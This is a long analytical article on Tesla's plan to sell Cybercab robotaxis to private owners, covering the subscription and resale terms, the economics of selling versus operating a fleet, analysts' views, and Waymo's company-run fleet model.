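A missed payment could have the same effect for longer. If the owner cancels the subscription or Tesla suspends the account, the Cybercab cannot be used on public roads. Tesla does not refund the rest of the month in either case. The owner still has to pay for the loan, insurance and parking, and an owner who parks on the street could not move the car for roadworks.

It is unclear how soon Tesla would act after a payment fails. Its Irish agreement for FSD (Supervised) allows it to suspend the function until the customer pays, but only after giving notice. A similar rule for the Cybercab would give the owner some time to replace an expired bank card. Notice would matter much more to a Cybercab owner, who could lose the use of the car rather than just a driving aid.

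### Selling the car after two years

An owner who wants to sell after two years needs Tesla's written permission. Anyone who sells or transfers the car without that permission faces a contractual penalty of at least $50,000, about $20,000 more than the car cost new, and Tesla can disable the car remotely. Tesla may also buy the car back at a market value it determines itself, according to Schock.

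Tesla has used a similar penalty before. In November 2023 it added a resale clause to its agreement for the Cybertruck, an electric pickup. Fortune (2023) reported that the clause let Tesla demand $50,000 or the proceeds of the sale, whichever was greater. Tesla aimed it at people who buy a scarce car only to resell it at a profit. The company withdrew the clause within days, reinstated it and dropped it again in 2024.

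The Cybertruck clause was milder in two respects. It restricted resale for only one year after delivery, according to InsideEVs, while the reported Cybercab terms have no end date. The Cybertruck agreement also fixed the buyback price in advance, at the list price minus $0.25 per mile driven, according to CarScoops. Under that formula, Tesla would pay $24,990 for a Cybercab with 20,000 miles. A Cybercab owner instead has to accept Tesla's valuation. Tesla also sets the price of new cars, and MisterGreen found that a cut in new prices quickly lowers the value of used ones.

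Hundreds of early Cybertruck buyers resold their trucks despite the threat. When Tesla put similar terms on a special edition of 350 cars in April 2026, Electrek doubted that the company would enforce them, because suing customers would be terrible publicity. Tesla would not need a court to remove the incentive to resell a Cybercab, because a new owner cannot use the car without a subscription, and Tesla can refuse to provide one or disable the car.

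Even an approved sale might not be easy, because the next owner would have to live in a service area and accept the monthly fee. That leaves far fewer potential buyers than for a used Model 3. The rule also covers transfers, so an owner needs permission to give the car to a relative. It is unclear what would happen to the car after a divorce or the owner's death.

### Compared with buying, leasing or paying for rides

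The table compares the private Cybercab with three more familiar arrangements. Lease and ride plans vary, so those columns describe common terms.

| | Ordinary purchase | Lease | Private Cybercab | Ride subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial cost | Full price, or a loan | Usually a small first payment | $29,990, or a loan | Little or nothing |
| If monthly payments to the provider stop | Car still drives | Customer must return the car | Car stops driving | Rides stop |
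| Where it can go | Any public road | Any public road, often with a mileage limit | Tesla's service areas | The operator's service areas |
| Lending it to family | Owner decides | Usually allowed | Owner aboard, or Tesla's approval | No car to lend |
| Earning fares | Allowed, subject to local rules | Usually forbidden | Only with Tesla's authorization | Not possible |
| Selling it | Owner decides | Leasing company owns the car | Only with Tesla's permission | Nothing to sell |
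| Who bears the loss in value | Owner | Mostly the leasing company | Owner | Operator |

An ordinary car buyer risks the car losing value, but can take it anywhere and sell it to anyone. Someone leasing a car cannot sell it, but avoids most of that risk. Cybercab buyers pay the full price and bear the loss in value, yet still need permission to sell. A lease would suit these terms better. If Tesla kept ownership and charged for the car's use, it would not need the resale ban, and a customer who moved away could return the car at the end of the contract.

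The comparison with paying for rides is closer. Both the Cybercab owner and the passenger have to stay inside a service area, but a passenger who moves away can stop paying. The owner's main advantage is a car that nobody else is using. It should be available without a wait at busy times, and the owner can leave a child seat or a coat in it. That may be worth a lot to someone who travels every day.

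For someone who travels little, owning a Cybercab probably costs more than paying for rides in one. The Chinese car channel 智行汽车 put the price of a ride at about $2.75 a mile, so the $299 monthly subscription fee would cover around 108 miles. A person who rides less than about three and a half miles a day would spend less on fares than on the subscription alone, before counting the price of the car.

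### Freeing a stuck car, and the first deliveries

Private owners also need a way to rescue a Cybercab that gets stuck, which a company fleet handles with its own staff. On December 3, Musk told Tesla's annual shareholder meeting that the company would sell only "a few" Cybercabs that month. According to Levin, Musk explained that Tesla had not finished the software an individual needs to use the car and "not have it get stuck somewhere and be unable to rescue it."

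A robotaxi company has remote assistance for such situations and can send an employee if that fails. Waymo's cars in California make about four such stops per hundred rides. At that rate, a household making two trips a day would need remote help two or three times a month. Tesla's rate may be quite different, and a remote worker can presumably resolve many stops quickly. Even a rare failure would matter more to an owner with one car than to a company that can send the passenger another.

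A robotaxi can usually pick people up at the curb, but a privately owned car may also have to enter a narrow garage, pass through a gate or leave a shared driveway. If it stops there, the owner has no steering wheel or pedals to move it with. The subscription includes remote support and roadside assistance, but a tow truck may take a while to arrive.

Musk did not explain whether the new software would let owners free the car themselves or help Tesla's staff do it. The Cybercab also has a hidden joystick, which Potter says has attracted federal scrutiny. It might be possible to use the joystick to move a stuck car a short distance, but the reported terms do not give owners that right.

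Musk expected the software in "like a week or two," which would be December 10 to 17. Sales to private customers had not begun when he spoke. If Tesla waits for the software, it will have two to three weeks to deliver the first cars before the end of the year, which is also the deadline for Brownlee's bet. Musk expected broader sales in 2027.

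## The case for selling Cybercabs, and the doubts of analysts

Tesla has said little about why it wants to sell Cybercabs to private customers when it intends to keep most of the cars. It gave its fullest explanation on an earnings call on October 21, 2026, about three weeks before it sent out the invitations.

### What Tesla told investors

When someone asked when customers' cars would be able to drive unsupervised, Tesla gave a target of the second quarter of 2027. Lars Moravy added that the company was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026, although every Cybercab it was building at the time went into its own fleet. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) quotes him as saying that as Tesla grew, it would mainly deliver "fully designed autonomous vehicles" to its customers, starting with the Cybercab. He said Tesla would start small,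 learn about delivery, ownership and fleet management, and then expand.

Musk immediately lowered expectations, saying that "the vast majority of the Cybercab stuff will be essentially Tesla-owned," according to Hogan's *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. He described the Cybercab as "transport as a service" and named the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster as the cars people would want to own.

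The two answers are compatible if Moravy was talking about Tesla's whole range and Musk only about the Cybercab. In the third quarter Tesla delivered 486,532 vehicles, 98% of them Model 3s and Model Ys. If it expects to sell self-driving cars in similar numbers, it has to learn how to hand over, service and rescue them, and a trial with a few two-seaters limits the damage from mistakes. Reuters' *Tesla invites select customers to buy Cybercab for personal use* (2026) also described the November offer as part of a push towards fully autonomous vehicles for customers.

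This is a believable reason for a pilot, and the missing rescue software that delayed the first sales is the kind of problem a pilot should uncover. But it justifies only a small number of sales. Hogan calls the first customers, who are paying full price, more or less beta testers.

Dow doubted that the car would be of any use to buyers. Tesla did not expect to give customers unsupervised software until mid-2027, and a Cybercab can't drive without it. The November terms addressed that objection, at least on paper. The Autonomy Subscription includes unsupervised driving within the service areas, so Cybercab buyers would get it several months before other Tesla owners.

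### The argument for selling in larger numbers

A business case for selling many Cybercabs can be put together from the sales terms and Tesla's accounts, though Tesla did not make one on the call.

The first argument for selling Cybercabs is that Tesla would need less capital. An operator has to pay for a robotaxi before collecting any fares from it. If Tesla sells 10,000 Cybercabs instead, it collects about $300 million at once. The buyers also provide parking, electricity and cleaning, for which a fleet operator needs depots and staff.

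The subscription then brings in $3,588 per car each year. Tesla hasn't disclosed what a Cybercab costs to build, but its cars earned an average gross margin of 18.1% in the third quarter, excluding regulatory credits. At that margin, Tesla would make about $5,400 in gross profit on each Cybercab it sold, and the subscription payments would exceed that after about a year and a half. Tesla has to pay for maintenance, tires and support out of the fee. But the owner pays every month whether or not they use the car, whereas a robotaxi earns nothing while it waits for a passenger.

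Tesla already had 1.74 million active subscriptions to FSD (Supervised) at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026). At the American price of $99 a month, these would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, though prices differ between countries. Private Cybercabs would take a long time to add much to that. Even 125,000 of them would add only about $450 million a year, or about $150 million if Tesla cut the fee to $99 a month.

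Tesla's factory in Texas has the equipment to build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, 苏 reports. At that rate, it could build as many cars as Waymo has in its fleet in about two weeks. Much of the cost of a production line is the same whether it is busy or idle, so Tesla has good reason to look for buyers outside its own ride service.

Actual production is far lower. Tesla built 464,391 vehicles in the third quarter, of which 457,387 were Model 3s and Model Ys, leaving about 7,000 for all its other models. Even if all of those had been Cybercabs, the line would have run at less than a quarter of its capacity. The factory's capacity therefore supports selling Cybercabs later, once Tesla can build them faster than its ride service can use them.

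Demand is the least certain part of the argument. Some people will pay for a car that nobody else uses, and more than 75% of Tesla's new cars in North America now come with a paid FSD subscription, so many of its customers are willing to pay monthly for driving software. But those customers also get a car with a steering wheel, which they can drive anywhere. Tesla hasn't published the number of invitations or orders for the Cybercab, and those numbers would not be a good measure of demand because the sale is invitation-only.

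### Would Tesla sell a profitable robotaxi?

Lambert attacked the idea of buying Cybercabs as an investment on September 7, four days after Tesla began looking for fleet buyers. If running the cars were profitable, he wrote, "Tesla wouldn't sell you a single one." Written out in full, with two premises that he leaves unstated, the argument is:

1. Tesla can keep any Cybercab it builds and run it in its own service.
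2. Because Tesla runs that service, it knows better than any buyer what a car earns there.
3. If a Cybercab were profitable to run, Tesla would keep it.
4. Tesla is offering Cybercabs for sale.
5. Therefore Tesla does not expect them to be profitable to run, and a buyer shouldn't either.

The third premise is too strong, because a company can sensibly sell a profitable asset if the sale brings in more than the asset would have earned. Over five years, a private sale brings Tesla $29,990 for the car and about $17,600 in subscription fees, or roughly $9,500 a year. Keeping a Cybercab is better for Tesla only if the car earns more than that after running costs.

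The number of miles a robotaxi must drive each day to earn Tesla more than a sale depends on its running costs. Under Tesla's 2019 assumptions of a $1.00 fare per mile and $0.18 per mile in running costs, with half the miles empty, a robotaxi makes $0.32 for every mile it drives and would need to drive about 82 miles a day. If running costs were $0.35 per mile, it would need about 174. This rough comparison leaves out interest, which favors selling. It also leaves out the car's value after five years and what Tesla spends on a subscriber's maintenance, both of which favor keeping the car.

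Tesla's unsupervised cars averaged around 170 miles a day in September. At that mileage, Tesla would do much better to keep a car than to sell it at the lower cost, and about equally well either way at the higher one. It would do better to sell a car that sits parked all day, whichever cost applies. Tesla could therefore sell some Cybercabs while making good money from the others, so a buyer can infer little from the sale alone about what a busy car earns.

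Musk's answer on the earnings call, six weeks after Lambert's article, also complicates the argument. If selling a Cybercab is a sign that it is unprofitable to run, then keeping the vast majority of them should be a sign that they are profitable. This is weak evidence, though, because Tesla may also be keeping the cars until it is ready to support private owners.

#### A shortage of money

Tesla's accounts suggest that it can afford to keep its Cybercabs, so it probably wouldn't need to sell profitable cars to raise cash. It had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. A full year of Cybercab production at 125,000 cars, valued at the retail price, would come to $3.75 billion, or about 8% of that.

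Tesla also has other uses for its cash. Operating income fell 56% to $718 million in the third quarter, which Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, attributes to higher spending on AI and on Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot. According to 金融界's *大摩看好特斯拉(TSLA.US)自动驾驶业务加速扩张 上调目标价至410美元* (2026), a Chinese report on Morgan Stanley's research, the investment bank expects Tesla's capital spending to be $20 billion in 2026 and $27.5 billion in 2027. It also expects Tesla to spend $9.7 billion more than it takes in during 2027. Even after that shortfall, Tesla could pay for a year's worth of Cybercabs several times over.

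Money could become a constraint if the fleet grew to the size Musk has talked about. A million Cybercabs at the retail price would cost $30 billion, two-thirds of Tesla's cash, and the company is also planning a chip factory that could eventually cost more than $100 billion. That might be a reason to look for fleet investors in a few years, but it can't explain the sale of a few cars in December.

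#### More cars than Tesla can use

A better explanation is that Tesla cannot yet use all its Cybercabs. The British bank HSBC put the number in Austin at 285 in a research note of November 16, which the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 summarized. That was only about half of the Cybercabs registered in Texas at the time, although Tesla was probably holding many of the others for the Dallas launch a few days later.

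But selling surplus cars would only partly solve the problem. Tesla's managers told investors that software was the main limit on the growth of the ride service, and that regulation was likely to matter more later. A private Cybercab depends on the same software and also has to stay in a service area. A sale does help if Tesla is short of chargers, cleaners, parking or passengers, because the buyer charges, cleans and parks the car and rides in it.

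The surplus may also be temporary. Morgan Stanley estimated that Tesla's robotaxis drove about 558,000 miles a week without supervision in October, up from 44,000 at the start of July, and that this figure had recently been growing by almost 30% a week. If growth continued at close to that pace, Tesla would soon want the cars for its own fleet.

#### Passing on the risk

Tesla might also sell a car that it expects to run at a profit, because it can't be sure of that profit. A sale replaces uncertain fares with a fixed price and a monthly fee, and the buyer bears any fall in the car's value, as MisterGreen did.

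This explains Tesla's behavior well, but it is a poor reason to buy the cars. Tesla knows more than anyone about what they earn, how long they last and when it will cut the price of new ones. If Tesla would rather not take those risks, an investor who does should ask for a discount or a guarantee. So Lambert's advice to fleet buyers still holds, even if he is wrong that the cars must be unprofitable.

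#### Franchises and leased aircraft

Companies in other industries routinely let others profit from what they make, and this doesn't mean that their products lose money. Restaurant chains let franchisees open restaurants, even very profitable ones, because franchisees invest their own money and usually take more care than salaried managers. Aircraft manufacturers sell planes to leasing companies, which profit by renting them to airlines.

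The comparisons to franchises and aircraft leasing are less convincing for the Cybercab because its owner would control so little. A franchisee hires the staff and runs the kitchen. The owner of a Cybercab fleet could keep the cars clean and charged, but Tesla would supply the software and presumably decide which car gets which passenger. A leasing company can take a plane back from an airline that stops paying and rent it to another, but a Cybercab's owner could not move it to Uber or Waymo because it works only with Tesla's software.

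Tesla would also be competing with its own customers. Boeing and Airbus don't run airlines, but Tesla intends to keep most Cybercabs for its own service in the same cities. When demand was low, it would have to choose between sending its own car to a passenger and sending an investor's car, which would mean sharing the fare. A contract could guarantee outside owners a share of the trips. Tesla has so far published only a form for expressions of interest, so fleet buyers can't know whether it would offer such a guarantee.

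#### Buyers who don't want a profit

The most convincing reply for the November offer is that its buyers want a car for their own use, not an investment. Carmakers sell millions of cars a year to people who will never make money from them. Whether a Cybercab is worth $29,990 and $299 a month to such a buyer depends far more on what else they could drive or ride in than on Tesla's opinion of the robotaxi business.

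Lambert's objection would apply again if Tesla let private owners add their cars to its ride service, which it hopes to do from the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest. According to 金融界, that depends on how mature the software is and whether Tesla can integrate the cars into its fleet management system. Moravy wanted to learn about fleet management, among other things, from the first private sales, so those sales may partly be preparation for adding owners' cars to the service.

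### What analysts made of the offer

HSBC gave the more critical of the two reported bank responses to the private sale. In its November 16 note, it kept its "Reduce" rating and a price target of $157, about 60% below the share price of $390.22. HSBC accepted that the sale was a step towards making a business of the Cybercab, but thought the car's price, the restrictions and unresolved regulatory questions would hold back demand.

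The restrictions worried HSBC more than the price. The Cybercab's main attraction is that it is cheap to operate and can work all day, but a private owner who isn't allowed to use it commercially gets little benefit from that. HSBC thought better demand would require permission for commercial use, an end to the regulatory doubts and a more attractive price.

Tesla could meet two of those conditions by itself, but lower prices could reduce its profit, which HSBC lists among the risks. According to HSBC, Musk thinks the monthly fee should match the $99 that Tesla charges for FSD. Cutting the fee to that level would make the car easier to sell but would remove about two-thirds of the subscription income.

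Morgan Stanley was more positive and called the offer an "encouraging next step," according to 金融界's *美股异动丨特斯拉盘前涨1.34% 开放个人用户订购为Cybercab商业化再添实质里程碑* (2026). It considered the service areas decisive because people will buy the car only if they are confident it can make their everyday trips. Each expansion of these areas therefore adds potential customers.

HSBC and Morgan Stanley disagree less than their tone suggests. Both see that the car's limits restrict the market, but HSBC judged the offer as it stood in November, while Morgan Stanley considered where it could lead. Tesla planned to take its robotaxis to Las Vegas, Jacksonville and Phoenix next. Morgan Stanley's view will look better if private cars are allowed to follow quickly, and HSBC's will if they remain confined to parts of eight cities.

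#### Morgan Stanley's $410

Morgan Stanley's target at the time of the offer was $410 a share. Its analyst Andrew Percoco had set it, with a "Hold" rating, on October 22, the day after Tesla's results, so it was not a response to the offer. 金融界 gives the full breakdown.

| Part of Tesla | Value per share | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| Network services related to FSD | $147 | 36% |
| Robotaxi | $123 | 30% |
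| Humanoid robots | $55 | 13% |
| Cars | $45 | 11% |
| Energy | $40 | 10% |
| Total | $410 | 100% |

The parts add up to the new target, and the $123 for robotaxis is close to the $120 a share in Morgan Stanley's note of October 16, when the target was still $400, according to 金融界's *大摩：Robotaxi贡献特斯拉(TSLA.US)目标价120美元/股 Roadster凸显与SpaceX技术协同潜力* (2026). Robotaxis made up 30% of the target both times, so the results made the bank only slightly more optimistic about them. The new target was still below the $417 that Morgan Stanley had set before cutting it to $400 in July, according to 中金在线's *大摩：将特斯拉目标价下调至400美元* (2026).

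The $123 is for the ride service and does not measure the value of selling Cybercabs to the public. Profit from those sales would fit better under the $45 for cars. The Autonomy Subscription might belong under the $147 for network services, the largest item, if Morgan Stanley groups it with other FSD subscriptions. If so, private ownership could eventually matter a good deal to the valuation, though a few cars in December will not change it.

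The breakdown also helps explain why the two banks value Tesla so differently. Without robotaxis and the FSD network services, Morgan Stanley's target would be $140, not far from HSBC's $157. HSBC may divide up the company in another way, but much of the gap probably comes from how much each bank expects self-driving to earn.

#### Other targets and the share price

ARK Invest gave the most optimistic forecast, repeating a long-term target of $4,400 on October 27 (Moadel, 2026, *Tesla Rises 4% as ARK Reiterates $4,400 Long-Term Price Target*). The target was more than eleven times the share price a few days earlier and depends on the success of robotaxis. JPMorgan had raised its target from $415 to $430 on October 22, with a "Neutral" rating (金融界, 2026, *小摩上调特斯拉目标价至430美元*). Both firms' targets, like Morgan Stanley's $410, are older than the private offer, so they can't be counted as support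 for it.

| Firm | Date (2026) | Rating | Target | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | October 22 | Hold | $410 | Before the offer |
| JPMorgan | October 22 | Neutral | $430 | Before the offer |
| ARK Invest | October 27 | – | $4,400, long-term | Before the offer |
| HSBC | November 16 | Reduce | $157 | Response to the offer |
| Morgan Stanley | December 4 | – | $440 | Three weeks after the offer |

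*Morgan Stanley Moves Tesla and Lucid Targets in Opposite Directions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the bank raised its Tesla target to $440 but gives no reason. Because the previous target was $410, the bank evidently hadn't changed it when Tesla announced the sale. The increase came a day after the shareholder meeting, where Musk had plenty of other business to discuss, so it is not good evidence that the bank changed its mind about private Cybercabs.

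On average, analysts were close to neutral on the shares by then. EconoTimes puts the average price target of 45 analysts at $421.98, slightly below the closing price of $424.76 on December 3. Individual targets ranged from $128.11 to $600. HSBC was not the only firm with a target near the bottom of that range, and ARK's long-term figure was far outside it.

Investors do not seem to have thought the private sale very important either. 金融界 connected it with a 1.34% rise before the market opened on November 18, but the offer was five days old by then, and the day-old news that Waymo had stopped using freeways could just as easily have helped Tesla. At $385.20, the shares were cheaper than when HSBC wrote its note, and almost exactly where they had closed on October 21, just before Moravy told investors that customers would get Cybercabs that year.

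## The case for a fleet that the company controls

Waymo's argument for running its own fleet is mainly about control. One operator can maintain, clean, charge, insure and update every car to the same standard, and can take a car off the road as soon as something looks wrong. Each car also carries many passengers a day, whose fares pay for its expensive sensors.

Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, responded to the comparison with Tesla in an interview at Stanford's business school by saying, "We are building the driver. We are not building vehicles" (McDowell, 2026). "The driver" is the software, sensors and computers that Waymo has moved from one vehicle model to the next. She expects the same system to power deliveries, long-haul trucks and private cars. Waymo started with rides because they teach the public about the technology, whereas many people turn off the driving aids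 in their own cars because they don't understand or trust them.

Mawakana also described a 2012 trial, when Waymo was still part of Google, in which employees tested a system that drove their cars on highways from ramp to ramp. The company told them to watch the road, but some put on makeup, shaved or turned around to plug something in. It then decided to develop only cars that never need an occupant to take over. The trial is a good argument against selling supervised software, as Tesla does, but it does not apply to the Cybercab, because its occupants do not have to supervise the driving.

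Control also helps when something goes wrong. Waymo issued a recall and worked on improvements after floodwater in San Antonio swept away one of its cars. A carmaker that recalls private cars may have to wait for their owners to bring them in, but Waymo can keep its cars at the depot until they are ready. Tesla keeps some control after a sale because it can disable a Cybercab remotely. But its staff don't see the car every day, so the owner may be the first to notice a dirty camera or a worn tire.

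The argument about expensive sensors depends on how many rides each car gives. In September, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California with roughly 2,100 cars, or 24 rides per car per day. The Stanford interviewer said Waymo's cars cost upwards of $100,000, which Mawakana neither confirmed nor disputed. If a $100,000 car lasts 200,000 miles at California's current rate of use, it gives about 28,000 rides, at a purchase cost of around $3.60 each. A household making two trips a day would need 38 years to take 28,000 rides. But a Cybercab has no lidar and costs $29,990, so its owner spends much less on equipment.

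### One car's day

A robotaxi starts the day at a depot, which has parking, chargers and space for cleaning and repairs. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 98 Jaguars and 102 of the newer Ojai vans at one depot. A depot that size needs a manager, technicians, cleaners and people to plug in the cars. Mawakana said some of Waymo's partners had moved drivers and logistics workers into jobs as depot managers and fleet operators. Other workers come in for shorter jobs as needed.

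Once staff have cleaned and checked the car, dispatch software sends it to a passenger or to an area where bookings are likely. Pickup is harder for people with poor eyesight when there is no driver to look out for. Waymo therefore lets them make the car honk so they can walk towards the sound.

If the car's software cannot handle something during a ride, such as an unusual lane closure, the car slows or stops and connects to a remote assistant, who can see its camera views. The assistant normally answers a question or suggests a path, and the car still steers and brakes itself. This is safer than remote driving, in which a connection delay could cause a crash.

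At four stops for remote help per hundred rides, a Waymo in California needs help about once a day. The 2,100 cars there would make roughly 2,000 requests a day, or more than 80 an hour. If each took five minutes, seven assistants could handle an average hour, but Waymo would need more for busy evenings and unexpected road closures. A large fleet needs far fewer assistants per car than a small one. Tesla could get the same benefit by using one team for its own robotaxis and its customers' Cybercabs, so it depends more on the number of cars than on who owns them.

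If remote advice fails, someone has to go to the car, so the company also needs field staff near every service area. Stumpf writes that Waymo's expansion plans require more remote staff as well as more vans.

Some cars will also need to charge during the day, preferably between the morning and evening peaks, because a robotaxi drives about 170 miles a day and its computers and sensors reduce its range. A new Jaguar I-PACE has an official range of roughly 240 miles without them. Herger counted the 200 cars at that depot, equal to around a sixth of Waymo's San Francisco fleet at the time, at about 2:30 on a Wednesday afternoon. Some were probably charging, though others may have had no passengers.

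The car returns to the depot when demand falls, or earlier if a passenger leaves a mess. Staff clean it, look for lost property, make repairs and plug it in again.

### The companies that help run Waymo's fleet

Mawakana said that partners run Waymo's fleet in some cities. An unnamed interviewee told the research firm In Practise that one partner, Moove, would operate the fleet in certain markets. The interviewee also thought that Waymo wanted other companies to run all its fleets and hoped to stop owning hardware.

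Waymo's spending plans, however, suggest that it intends to keep owning cars. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company will use part of a new $5 billion loan to expand its fleet to 20,000 vehicles. A company trying to stop owning cars would be unlikely to borrow money to buy more. Waymo may still leave more of the daily work to partners as the fleet grows.

The car rental company Avis and the ride-hailing company Lyft were also among Waymo's partners in 2025, according to *Waymo’s co-CEO on the challenge of scaling robotaxis safely*. A Bloomberg report from November 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026), still names Lyft and Uber but describes the other partners only as fleet management companies, so it is unclear what Avis does for Waymo now.

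Uber's role in Waymo's service is shrinking. *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026) reported in June that Waymo's cars had left Uber's app there after a three-year pilot. Uber still has exclusive access to Waymo's passengers in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo will introduce its own app in both cities in January 2028 (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*). Uber will then also be able to offer other companies' driverless cars there. Huang (2026), in *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi role as app control battle intensifies*, expects the Uber contract itself to end in May 2028.

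Mawakana told Bloomberg that booking through Uber was "a little bit of a crapshoot" because passengers could not be sure of getting a Waymo. People who had used Waymo's own app in other cities wanted the same service everywhere. She also said it was important for Waymo to have a direct relationship with its riders.

Waymo and Uber had also disagreed about the quality of the service. According to 凤凰网's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report, Waymo criticized Uber's route planning and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber felt restricted in how it could deploy them. When a group of Waymos got lost in Atlanta in May, people familiar with the matter reportedly blamed Uber's routing. Uber had sent Waymo a letter about Waymo's cars illegally passing school buses.

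These disputes support Waymo's argument for having one company in charge. If Waymo writes the driving software and Uber plans the routes, the two have to agree on the cause of a problem before either can fix it. Their political interests differ too. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of a platform's trips during a three-year pilot, a rule that would limit a company like Waymo far more than Uber.

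### Toyota and privately owned cars

Waymo is open to private ownership. In April 2025, it reached a preliminary agreement with Toyota to explore working together, including on driving technology for personally owned cars. The companies announced the next phase on October 30, 2026, two weeks before Tesla's Cybercab invitations. According to Waymo (2026), they will "continue to explore" the technology for private Toyotas, but gave no model, price or date.

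After 18 months, the partnership's plans for robotaxis are much more definite than its plans for a private car, which is still only an idea. Toyota will build a driverless version of its bZ4X electric SUV at its Takaoka plant in Japan and install Waymo's hardware in the same building. The companies will start testing a fleet in Japan in 2027 and plan to send cars to the United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in later years.

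Mawakana said that Waymo would reach private cars by licensing its driving system to carmakers. Toyota, for example, could sell a car equipped with that system. She expects the equipment to be built into such cars very differently, because some people do not want to own a car that looks like today's Waymos.

A licensed car would raise many of the same questions as the Cybercab, and Waymo has not explained who would provide updates and remote help or what they would cost. Waymo would also give up some of the control it values in a fleet, because the owner would look after the car and the carmaker would be responsible for some of the repairs.

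Mawakana does not expect private cars to replace ride services. She said it made little sense to fill city centers with cars that sit in garages all day. A driverless car could instead drop off its owner and go home, which would save a parking space but add an empty trip. A fleet car could pick up another rider nearby.

### How much the fleet costs

Waymo has needed a lot of money to get this far. It raised $5.6 billion in October 2024 (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*) and another $16 billion in February 2026. EVMagz puts the total after the February round at about $27 billion. In October 2026, Waymo added the $5 billion loan, its first debt financing.

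Waymo originally sought a loan of $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Octus, which covers corporate debt. One of its sources said that even this would be among the largest financings on record for a company with negative EBITDA, meaning that it loses money before interest, taxes and certain accounting charges. Lenders were confident enough to offer more. However, Dina (2026), in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*, cites a Bloomberg report that Waymo will pay 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate. On $5 billion, that margin alone costs about $260 million a year.

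Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets rather than separately. The division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). Its revenue grew 8%, but that is a poor measure of Waymo's own revenue growth because the division includes other businesses, such as internet services.

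At that rate, Other Bets loses $8.2 billion a year, so the $21 billion that Waymo raised in 2026 would cover the whole division's losses for about two and a half years. Alphabet can afford much more, since its operating income was $40.6 billion in the same quarter, about 20 times the division's loss. Few competitors have a parent company that could support them for so long.

The cars may be a smaller part of the cost than they seem. Waymo needs about 15,500 more cars to grow its fleet from 4,488 to 20,000. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.55 billion, less than Other Bets lost in one quarter. Waymo also has to pay for software development, new depots and staff, and it would still have to pay for much of this if private owners bought the cars. Selling the cars would therefore reduce its need for capital, but perhaps not by much.

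Waymo has not published the cost of each generation of vehicle, so it is hard to measure how fast the price is falling. The hardware has become simpler. A student at the Stanford event said that the sixth-generation system has 13 cameras instead of 29 and four lidar sensors instead of five. Mawakana replied that Waymo was trying to cut the cost without losing capability. Ojai vans have been available to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles since August (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). Waymo said that month that it had built its own computer chip, which could also save money at scale.

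### Growth targets and the pace of expansion

Waymo set a target of a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Burnett reports in *Waymo's metric for 2026 success* that Mawakana called this an "inflection point." The company also planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities during the year, including London and Tokyo.

| Target | Deadline | Latest progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million paid rides a week | End of 2026 | More than 500,000 |
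| More than 20 additional cities | End of 2026 | Nine, all in the US |
| 8,000 cars | End of 2026 | 4,488 in November |
| 20,000 cars | End of 2027 | 4,488 in November |

The city count is based on the six areas Waymo served in February and the 15 it serves now. Burnett's account of the plan includes testing as well as commercial launches, which would make the city target easier to meet. The ride target is less ambiguous, and Waymo looks likely to miss both it and the 2026 fleet target. To reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, Waymo would have to add more than 1,100 a month, about nine times its pace between June and November.

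Waymo takes a long time to open a new city because it does so in stages. In Munich, where it plans to start a service in 2027, it first maps the streets and tests its cars with specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). Dallas is further along, but when Waymo ended its waiting list there in August, it was still testing at an airport and had not started driverless freeway tests. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes those tests as the final step before offering freeway routes to passengers.

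Waymo defends this pace as necessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that better AI is not enough to deploy cars safely at scale. Mawakana attributes the company's lead to patience and says that the number of cities it enters is not what matters. She also blames heavy snow, which still limits where Waymo can operate, and the fact that some cities where the technology could work do not yet have suitable rules.

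Expansion can be much faster once a service is running. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area within one week. Together they covered about three-quarters as much area as the whole Bay Area zone did in September.

Slow growth is also a weaker argument for private sales than it seems, because Cybercab owners have to wait for Tesla to open each area too. If Tesla expands faster than Waymo, the reason will be its software, testing or attitude to risk, and these will help its own fleet as much as private owners.

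### Cars without passengers

Demand for rides changes during the day, so a fleet large enough for Friday evening has too many cars at four in the morning. Uber drivers can go home when there is little work, and Uber does not have to pay for their parked cars, but Waymo has to pay for every car in its fleet, including the idle ones.

Uber's app partly solves this problem by mixing Waymos with human drivers. The Waymos can stay busy all day while people with their own cars cover the peaks. But this mixture also made booking a Waymo a "crapshoot." When Waymo introduces its own app in Austin and Atlanta, it can guarantee a driverless car, but passengers will have to wait unless it has enough cars for the busiest hours.

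A Waymo in California is parked for most of the day. Its 170 miles a day take eight and a half hours at an average speed of 20 miles an hour, and it has a passenger for only half of those miles. Its utilisation, the share of time it spends carrying paying passengers, is therefore about 18%. That is still roughly two to four times the 5% to 10% that Musk gave for private cars in 2016.

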